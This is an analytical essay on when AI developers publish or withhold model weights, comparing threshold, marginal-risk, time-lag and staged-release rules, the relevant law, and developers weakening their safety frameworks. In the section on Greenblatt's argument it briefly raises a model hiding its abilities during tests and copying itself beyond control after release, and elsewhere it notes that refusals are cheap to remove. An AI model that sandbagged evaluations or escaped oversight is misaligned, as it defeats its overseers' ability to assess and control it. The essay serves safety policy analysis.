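OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly uses fixed thresholds, which test whether a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, regardless of what other models can do. In the April 2025 version, which applied when OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model reached "High" in biology and chemistry if it gave people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI measured this help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline didn't rise as newer models spread.

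Under OpenAI's rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Meta's framework gives its board oversight but does not say that the board can reverse a release decision.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI first applied the fixed threshold, asking whether the model reached High either as released or after an attacker fine-tuned it. As an additional check, it compared the model with other open-weight models to assess marginal risk.

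Thinking Machines relied more heavily on marginal risk when it published Inkling, because stronger open models already existed. But it called a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. This addition is sensible because a model that can explain why an explosive device failed from a photograph is more dangerous than one that has the same knowledge of explosives but can't process images.

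The result of a marginal-risk rule depends on the baseline. Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open was a large advance over earlier American models, and Meta advertised it as one, but it was not a large advance over everything people could already download, including Kimi K3. For misuse, the baseline should include models from every country, since an attacker can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

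Meta's April framework uses more than one baseline. It covers only catastrophes that people couldn't cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which compares the model with a world that has no such AI. But Meta defines an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with people who may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A new model exactly as helpful as Kimi K3 could show a large effect against the first baseline and none in the uplift study.

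A competitor's release can also shift a rule from a fixed threshold towards marginal risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another company released a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition would be difficult to meet for long with open weights.

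### Time lags and staged release

Under a time-lag rule, a developer publishes each version a set time after its successor appears. xAI announced such a rule but has not kept to its dates. Meta's recent releases follow a similar pattern without a fixed delay. PyTorch identified Muse Spark Open as version 1.2. Meta published it 43 days after releasing version 1.3 and three days after introducing Muse Wonder.

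The safety argument for a lag is that it gives other open models time to catch up and defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hosted model leads the best open model by 12 points on a dangerous task, and open models gain 3 points a month. The lead would disappear after four months, so a developer that released the weights after two months would release a model still 6 points ahead. If open models gained only 1 point a month, the lead would last a year. A fixed lag therefore reflects marginal risk only roughly, but outsiders can easily check it, and defenders such as hospitals could plan around a firm date.

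In a staged release, the developer moves to the next step only when the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines proposes to begin with API access for a limited group, widen this to monitored public access, and then add hosted fine-tuning before considering whether to release the weights. Cybersecurity defenders would be among the first users, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had the same model. Anthropic similarly gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

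Hosted fine-tuning is also useful to defenders. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

A developer using staged release may stop at hosted fine-tuning and reconsider publication a year later, when defences have improved. But Thinking Machines acknowledged that it had not yet written a complete release standard. It still has to decide what evidence justifies each step, what should halt the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. Without those details, a staged release gives the developer better information but doesn't commit it to any particular response.

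*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends tiers of release in which a developer must assess risks and demonstrate safety to release more openly. Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model also replaces the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Tiers work well with staged release, because a developer can expand access in stages up to the widest tier that current evidence supports.

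The open-weights tier is the only one that a developer can't move a model back out of, so placing a model there should require stronger evidence than, for example, expanding an API from a thousand customers to a million. Toh and Jain's warning about derivatives supports the same conclusion. If tests of a base model reveal little about its fine-tunes, a model that barely qualifies for the open tier will probably have some derivatives that don't qualify.

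### One model under four rules

Suppose a company has so far kept its model Heron 2 closed. It launched the successor, Heron 3, on 1 July, and on 1 September it considers publishing Heron 2's weights. After worst-case fine-tuning, Heron 2 completes 62% of 200 tasks related to biological weapons. The best model that people can already download completes 64% after the same fine-tuning.

The company might have adopted any of the following rules:

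- **Fixed threshold:** keep the weights closed if the model scores 50% or more.
- **Marginal risk:** publish if the model is no more than 3 points ahead of the best open model.
- **Time lag:** publish three months after the successor appears.
- **Staged release:** publish after monitored public access and then three months of hosted fine-tuning, if neither reveals serious misuse.

Heron 2 has completed its period of public access without serious incidents, but the company has not yet offered fine-tuning. The table shows the decision on 1 September and three variations.

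| Situation | Fixed threshold | Marginal risk | Time lag | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 scores 62%, best open model 64% | Keep closed | Publish | Wait until 1 October | Start hosted fine-tuning |
| Heron 2 scores 62%, best open model 40% | Keep closed | Keep closed | Wait until 1 October | Start hosted fine-tuning |
| Heron 2 scores 45%, best open model 40% | Publish | Keep closed | Wait until 1 October | Start hosted fine-tuning |
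| Scores as in the first row, but no Heron 3 | Keep closed | Publish | Keep closed | Start hosted fine-tuning |

In the first row, the fixed threshold would keep Heron 2 closed, but the marginal-risk rule would allow an open release because dangerous ability is already public. Keeping the model closed would deny attackers very little, unless the existing open model's developer is about to be the last one to publish at that level. In the third row, the fixed threshold would allow an open release because Heron 2 is below the level the company considers dangerous, but the marginal-risk rule would not, because Heron 2 would still be the most capable open model on this test. A marginal-risk rule is therefore stricter for the first developer to release an open model at a given level than for those who follow.

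The time-lag rule does not use the scores. In the second row, the company would wait a month and then publish a model 22 points ahead of anything available, having learned nothing new in between. In the fourth row, it would never publish, even though the model is no more dangerous than in the first. The staged rule leads to the same decision in every row because its next step is reversible. The differences between the rows would matter only when the company decided whether to go beyond hosted fine-tuning, and under the rule as written it would check only for misuse. If people with harmful aims wait for the weights, the company could find no misuse and publish a very dangerous model.

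Measurement error affects the rules differently as well. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the relevant skills, the standard error of a score s is

√(s(1 − s) / 200)

Heron 2's score of 62% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The score is 12 points above the fixed threshold, or about three and a half standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Heron 2 scored 2 points below the best open model. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 4.8 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 11 points below the open model to 7 points above it. Heron 2's true lead could therefore be well over the 3-point limit. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the interval, but a company that uses a marginal-risk rule should expect to need more tests than one that uses a fixed threshold.

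A company could combine the rules, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but it has to specify whether a model must pass both tests or only one. Heron 2's weights stay closed on 1 September if it must pass both the fixed threshold and the marginal-risk test, but the company publishes them if passing either is enough. Readers can't tell which will happen if the company says only that it "considers absolute and marginal risk".

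### What the law adds when release status changes

The European Union's AI Act imposes fewer duties on some open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a closed successor to a small open model therefore takes on extra paperwork.

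As Constantin noted, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. That threshold is a tenth of Meta's compute criterion for frontier models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether the models are open or closed. Releasing a model openly makes some of these duties harder to meet, since the developer can't see incidents on private machines.

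The exemption also depends on the licence. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said a licence isn't open-source for this purpose if it requires separate commercial terms above a certain scale. The licences of Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8-Max both require such terms, so the two models would probably not qualify for the exemption even if they posed no systemic risk.

People who modify a model can become responsible for it as developers in their own right. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original's training compute is unknown and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

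A hospital is in no danger of reaching this limit. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token. If the hospital trains Muse Spark Open once through 10,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than a millionth of the limit. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little computation, so someone who publishes a copy without safeguards wouldn't become its developer under the Commission's test either. The test misses many dangerous modifications for the same reason.

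The US Congress has not passed a law that sets conditions for publishing weights. For a few months in 2025, a federal export rule treated models differently depending on whether their weights were published. It required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign data centre but not to publish them online. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

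California goes further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that covers their capability thresholds, which they choose themselves. They can change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

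The Californian law also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, so Meta would find it hard to argue that the model was the same as the hosted one. A developer that released the exact weights it had been hosting could more easily argue that no new report was required, even though the risks would be very different.

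Federal bills could have the same gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A test before first deployment isn't enough for a model family that switches from closed to open release. The developer would also need to repeat the test, with fine-tuning, before publishing the weights.

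## Whether developers should commit to release rules in advance

An advance commitment is a public rule for when a developer will or won't publish a model's weights, set before the developer tests the model. The rule can be a ceiling, such as "we won't publish a model that scores above 50% on this biology test", which limits dangerous releases. It can also be a floor, such as "we'll publish every model below that score within six months", which limits closures and helps people who build on the weights plan ahead.

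Meta and OpenAI have published ceilings, which limit what they will release. xAI set a floor, a commitment to release, when it promised to open old Grok models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Alexandr Wang co-wrote before he joined Meta, calls for cost-benefit analysis and rejects "a precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks". A developer can meet that objection by applying a floor only to models that stay under its ceiling.

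### Deciding before the launch

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them, but they can still release a model they wrongly kept closed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma" and concludes that it makes every step before release more important.

A developer could be careful without announcing a rule, so the case for a rule depends on when the company would otherwise decide. By launch week it has paid for the training, briefed its partners and perhaps promised a date, and its rivals are about to release their own models. In October 2026, according to Lambert, Reflection and Mistral announced their models' scores, and Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either had published any weights. There is no sign that a Meta tester found a worrying biology result that week, but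 a tester who did would have been asking the company to give up its chance to release before its rivals.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) helps explain why rivals have so much influence on timing. In its economic analysis, a company decides in each period whether to open its model permanently or keep it closed and decide again later. A closed model earns money from API customers, and the amount depends on the quality of the best open alternative. A rival's good open release therefore reduces what the company gains by waiting, even though the company has learned nothing new about its own model's dangers.

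If a company writes its release rules a year before a launch, it can weigh safety against revenue without the pressure of a pending release, and employees can cite the rules when the launch approaches. Anthropic (2026) reported that its own rules had worked this way. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels, and the company said this requirement pushed it to build better filters for chemical and biological content. The filters exist, but the account of what prompted them is Anthropic's own, and it concerns hosted models.

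Committing to release rules in advance would also help users. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to open it, a hospital could not know whether to train on the promised weights of version 1.2 or wait for something better. If Meta had published a test and a deadline for that decision, the hospital could have made a reasonable guess.

### A two-period example

A small calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a published model gives people a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability p, it also causes harm H in each period, where H is larger than b. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if the developer has kept it closed.

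If the developer waits, it publishes in the second period only if the model turns out to be safe, so waiting is worth (1 − p)b. If it could recall weights, publishing now would be worth

b − pH + (1 − p)b

because it would withdraw a harmful model after one period. The second-period terms are the same for both choices, so publishing now is better when b > pH, or when H/b is below 1/p.

Without recall, a harmful model goes on causing harm in the second period, and publishing now is worth 2(b − pH). This is more than (1 − p)b only when

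H/b < (1 + p) / (2p)

If p is 0.05, the limit falls from 20 to 10.5. For a model with b = 1 and H = 15, publishing now is worth 1.20 with recall and waiting is worth 0.95, so the developer should publish. Without recall, publishing now is worth 0.50, so the developer should wait.

The answer can depend on whether rivals release equivalent weights. Suppose a rival will do so at the start of the second period with probability r, whether or not the weights are harmful. If it does, people get the second-period benefit and harm regardless of what the first developer did, so the irreversibility of the first developer's release adds no harm.

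| Situation | Publish now if H/b is below | Limit at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights can be recalled | 1/p | 20 |
| No recall, no rival | (1 + p) / (2p) | 10.5 |
| No recall, rival publishes with probability r | (1 + (1 − r)p) / ((2 − r)p) | 13.7 if r = 0.5 |
| No recall, rival certain to publish | 1/p | 20 |
| No recall, waiting teaches nothing | 1/p | 20 |

If equivalent weights are available before the first period, the developer's choice makes little difference to benefit or harm. This may have been roughly true of gpt-oss-120b on biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

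The last row of the table covers a developer that learns nothing by waiting. It would face the same gamble a period later, so it should publish now if the gamble is worth taking at all. Real developers can be close to this position. If a model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.3%, a year without one is almost no evidence that the model is safe. A developer that withholds weights for safety reasons should therefore be able to name what it expects to learn, such as the result of a laboratory trial.

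So far the example supports waiting, but not necessarily a commitment to wait. The case for a commitment also requires the company's interests to differ from everyone else's. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference by assuming that a laboratory counts only a share χ of the harm it causes. In the example, this divides the limit by χ. A company that counts a tenth of the harm would publish without recall at any H/b below 105, ten times the limit for society. It could also write a lax rule for the same reason, so outsiders should have a say in where the ceiling is set.

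### Ryan Greenblatt's argument about biological risk

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign for one of the most obvious limits on open releases, which is to withhold the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He took this position despite estimating that publishing such weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping the models closed behind good safeguards.

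Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt assumed killed about 30 million people. He put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so an estimate of 100,000 requires a chance closer to 0.3%, or some allowance for much worse pandemics. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

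He still thought publishing would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about later AI systems escaping human control. Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internals and retrain it freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people in a world of 8 billion. Five years of open weights at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 500,000 people, which would be offset if open weights reduced the larger risk by about one part in 3,200. If the larger risk is a thousand times smaller, they would have to reduce it by almost a third, which is hard to believe.

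One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could filter biology out of small models, publish them, and keep most of the research benefit. The response was that researchers do use Llama models with 70 billion weights and would move to larger ones as the tools improved.

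Another objection was that very few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his figures, and that publicity after an attack might inspire others. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. There was also a concern that a model might hide its abilities during the developer's tests and, once published, copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. If that is likely, open weights could increase the risk that Greenblatt hoped they would reduce.

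Greenblatt supported holding companies to promises they had already made, and thought they should weaken one only after making a clear public case. He also expected open release to become harmful as models grew more capable, for example once they could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or survive and copy themselves without help. He therefore mainly disputes where to set the capability ceiling for open releases. He noted that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, so a developer that adopts a low ceiling should promise that access too.

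### Objections to fixed rules

The objection with the most experience behind it is that capability measurements are too weak to support fixed rules. After more than two years of using fixed capability levels, Anthropic found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

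A rule can specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This approach adds filters to a hosted model, but it keeps open weights from being published at all, which is a much greater loss to users. If every strong model does well enough on the quick tests that danger can't be ruled out, a cautious rule could become a ban on publishing strong models, except those whose developers have removed the dangerous knowledge. Some people would welcome that, but a developer should say so openly and not present its rule as a neutral test.

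Thresholds can also become outdated, since a ceiling that is sensible in 2026 may keep a model closed in 2028 even though anyone can download a better one. In September 2026, Mozilla put the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months, so one developer's refusal to publish may delay attackers only briefly. A marginal-risk rule adjusts automatically, but in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had judged gpt-oss against "a moving target", without external oversight. They noted that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A better solution is to review the threshold on fixed dates unrelated to launches. Meta already promises a review at least once a year, but it can also make changes in between.

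Developers can also game a fixed test. They might test an early version, fine-tune it half-heartedly or use an exemption. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a footnote that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025. Under the footnote, models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below OpenAI's High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Few readers would notice this exemption, which OpenAI's list of twelve changes didn't mention. It is reasonable for most derivatives, but would be a serious gap if a developer applied it to a model trained further on biology. Private tests run by outsiders would make gaming harder, though outsiders depend on the developer for access before release.

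Withholding weights also hurts defenders. Commey compares how long different groups take to find a substitute for a model they can't download. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that the group would gain at that date from an immediate release. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release would add 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.

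These rates are assumptions, and the comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes and so would gain nearly the full 100%. Commey also compared controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions, and each came out best under some assumptions. Developers therefore can't use the model to decide whether to publish, but it does show what they should try to measure.

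A ceiling can include early access for defenders. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that operators of critical infrastructure could receive a dangerous model before its wide release, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has had time to fix it. Commey points out that this helps only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose that defenders take six months on average, also at a constant rate, so μ = 2 per year, and that the early-access window lasts half a year. The chance that a given defender finishes in time is

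μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)/2)) ≈ 52%

with λ = 0.95. About half the defenders would get no head start, so a developer shouldn't assume that a short window protects everyone who receives the model.

Zuckerberg's objection to concentrated power, that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has a poor historical record, also applies to ceilings. Most of his own remedies, however, are services that Meta would run, including personal agents, free versions and an auction for extra computing power. They would spread the use of AI widely but leave Meta in control of it. His objection is stronger against a company that sets a ceiling alone, because that company decides what everyone else may have. A floor partly answers the objection by requiring the company to give up control of models that pass the test.

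### Developers rewriting their own rules

An advance commitment does little to constrain a developer that can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the evaluation organisation METR, found that all twelve policies it covered include provisions for revision. Policies need some way to change, but the company a policy is supposed to restrain can usually change it itself.

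With help from language models, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and judged whether each important change made the commitment stronger or weaker. Of the 306 important changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account. Where an account existed, 64% of changes failed this test on a strict reading, and 30% failed on a lenient reading that accepted a mention of the general subject. Weakened commitments failed the strict test more often than strengthened ones (70% compared with 52%).

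| Developer and date of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the developer's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep enabling research and government access for outside testing | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
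| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI research: progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" | Partly, as a "sharpened" definition |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only while clearly ahead of competitors | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 50% on a named test | General risk criteria without that number | xAI published no account |

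The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48% of all changes. Meta's April 2026 revision, for example, contains 57 additions and only 11 weakenings. Meta's description of the new version as "more rigorous" is fair to most of the document, but one of the weakenings replaced the "do not release" commitment for high-risk models. To someone worried about open weights, that change matters more than a dozen new reporting duties.

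No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and the models he used as checks often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The models agreed with him much more closely on the direction of change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found unexplained weakening at xAI and Google DeepMind, but warned that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document. Some of the old commitments may also have been badly designed.

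Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest test of whether a well-known promise can hold. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, citing ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and security requirements that one company probably couldn't meet alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the revision the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless.

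Committing to release rules in advance has some value. Anthropic's earlier safety policy led the company to build safeguards before it revised the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. But such commitments seem weakest when keeping them would mean falling behind a competitor, which is also when a limit on open-weight releases would matter most.

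Developers have several times revised their rules shortly before a release. Meta changed its high-risk rule the day before it launched Muse Spark. By 28 March 2025 it had also replaced its first framework with an altered file under the same version number. Zhu found that the edit narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April. It published no assessment of Llama 4 against the framework, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out in *Beyond the Binary*, so outsiders can't tell whether the edit made a difference. xAI replaced its draft framework on 20 August 2025, three days before it published Grok-2.5, though that model was already old.

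Weakening a release rule around a launch may be innocent, since companies often update several documents then. A developer could remove the suspicion by promising that any weakening takes effect only after 90 days and never applies to a model already in testing. It could still correct a bad rule for later models. Zhu proposes a separate duty to list every important change and whether it strengthens or weakens the rules, which would let outsiders see what the developer was about to do. California law gives a developer up to 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so readers may learn of a weakening only after the weights are online.

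### Which switches a rule would have governed

Even an unchangeable rule would have applied to only some of the switches between open and closed releases. The table covers a ceiling based on dangerous capabilities.

| Switch | Would a ceiling have governed it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release in 2019 | In spirit, but OpenAI had no capability test with a stated threshold |
| GPT-3, closed in 2020 | Only in part, since OpenAI also wanted the revenue |
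| Mistral Large, closed in 2024 | No, there was no stated safety reason |
| gpt-oss, opened in 2025 | Yes, OpenAI tested it against a threshold |
| Closed Qwen models, 2025–2026 | No, there was no stated safety reason |
| Muse Spark, closed in April 2026 | Possibly, if the biological risk was decisive |
| Qwen3.8-Max, opened in August 2026 | Yes, if Alibaba had adopted one |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes, Meta reported that it met the framework's thresholds |

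A capability ceiling mainly affects decisions to open a model, because it can stop a company from publishing one but can't require it to. If Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed to sell access, it would have complied with any ceiling, however strict. No capability rule in use today would have prevented closures made for revenue.

Muse Spark is harder to classify. When Meta published its first framework in 2025, one commentary, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interpreted it to mean that Meta wouldn't publish the weights of a dangerous model but might still offer it through an API. Meta did roughly that with Muse Spark, which fits Wang's safety explanation but would also fit a decision made for revenue, because a company can comply with a rule without being influenced by it. We would learn more from a case where a company wanted to publish a model but its own rule prevented it, and none of the switches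 in the table is clearly such a case.

A floor, or a commitment to release models that meet set conditions, would have applied to the models that were closed for commercial reasons. If Alibaba had promised to publish every Max model that passed its safety tests within six months of launch, it could still have sold exclusive access at first, but it would later have had to publish the weights, show that the model had failed the tests, or break its promise in public. Companies will resist this, since six months of exclusive sales may not cover the cost of training. Alibaba and Mistral would first need to publish a framework, because neither is among the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and neither a ceiling nor a floor adopted by a single developer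 solves that problem.

### What a developer could promise its existing users

A company that wants to keep its freedom to close a model family could still promise decent treatment to the people who built on its earlier weights. This promise would apply whether the company closed the family for revenue or for safety.

Existing proposals deal with parts of this problem. Zhu's proposal covers changes to safety frameworks, and the work by Özcan and colleagues covers the conditions for publishing. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of commercial software and connected devices to handle security flaws for a support period, normally at least five years, and to provide a contact for reporting them. It isn't clear how far the Act applies to a file of model weights. No developer discussed here has adopted a full set of duties for closing an open family.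 The four duties below are suggestions based on the difficulties that users such as the hospital face.

A developer could commit to announcing, perhaps six months ahead, that it doesn't plan to publish the next version's weights. Before Muse Spark, users had only press reports based on unnamed sources. With official notice, a hospital could have postponed an expensive round of training on Llama 4 or saved copies of the files it needed. Notice creates little safety risk, because the old weights are already public. The main drawback for the developer is that competitors learn its plans. If a late test result forces a sudden closure, the developer could instead give notice the same day and extend the support period.

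A developer could commit in advance to investigating serious flaws in the last open version, and testing fixes for them, for at least a year after closing the family. Two years might be better, given how long people keep using old Llama models. In Mozilla's survey, 22% of developers named a lack of specialised support as a challenge. Teams that had stopped using open models also named operational problems more often than teams that had stayed, while the two groups differed little on cost and compliance. The commitment would cover only the developer's official files, since the developer can't test thousands of derivatives.

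The developer would publish fixes as full weights and, where possible, as small adapters, along with the tests it used to check them. Maintainers of forks could then repeat the tests on their own models. Like any patch, these fixes would help careful users more than they would hinder criminals. Publishing them can also do some harm, because an attacker who compares the old and new weights may learn where the flaw is and exploit it in copies that nobody has updated. For flaws that mainly help attackers, the developer should warn hosting companies first and leave the details out of the public notice.

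The developer would keep an address for reports of flaws, acknowledge each report within a fixed time, and publish a list of known flaws that people can subscribe to. This duty would require the fewest resources of the four and could continue after the support period ends. It would also help people whom patches don't reach. For example, a hospital that can't retrain its model can add a manual check once it knows the model confuses two drugs.

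A developer could rewrite these promises as easily as a safety framework unless it put them in the licence or a contract. A term in the licence of the last open version would be hard to withdraw from people who had already accepted it, although a small hospital might struggle to enforce it against a company the size of Meta. Developers might also publish fewer models, because each release would add future duties. Limiting those duties to widely used model families and a fixed period would keep the burden small. A start-up publishing its first model could reasonably offer only the contact address.
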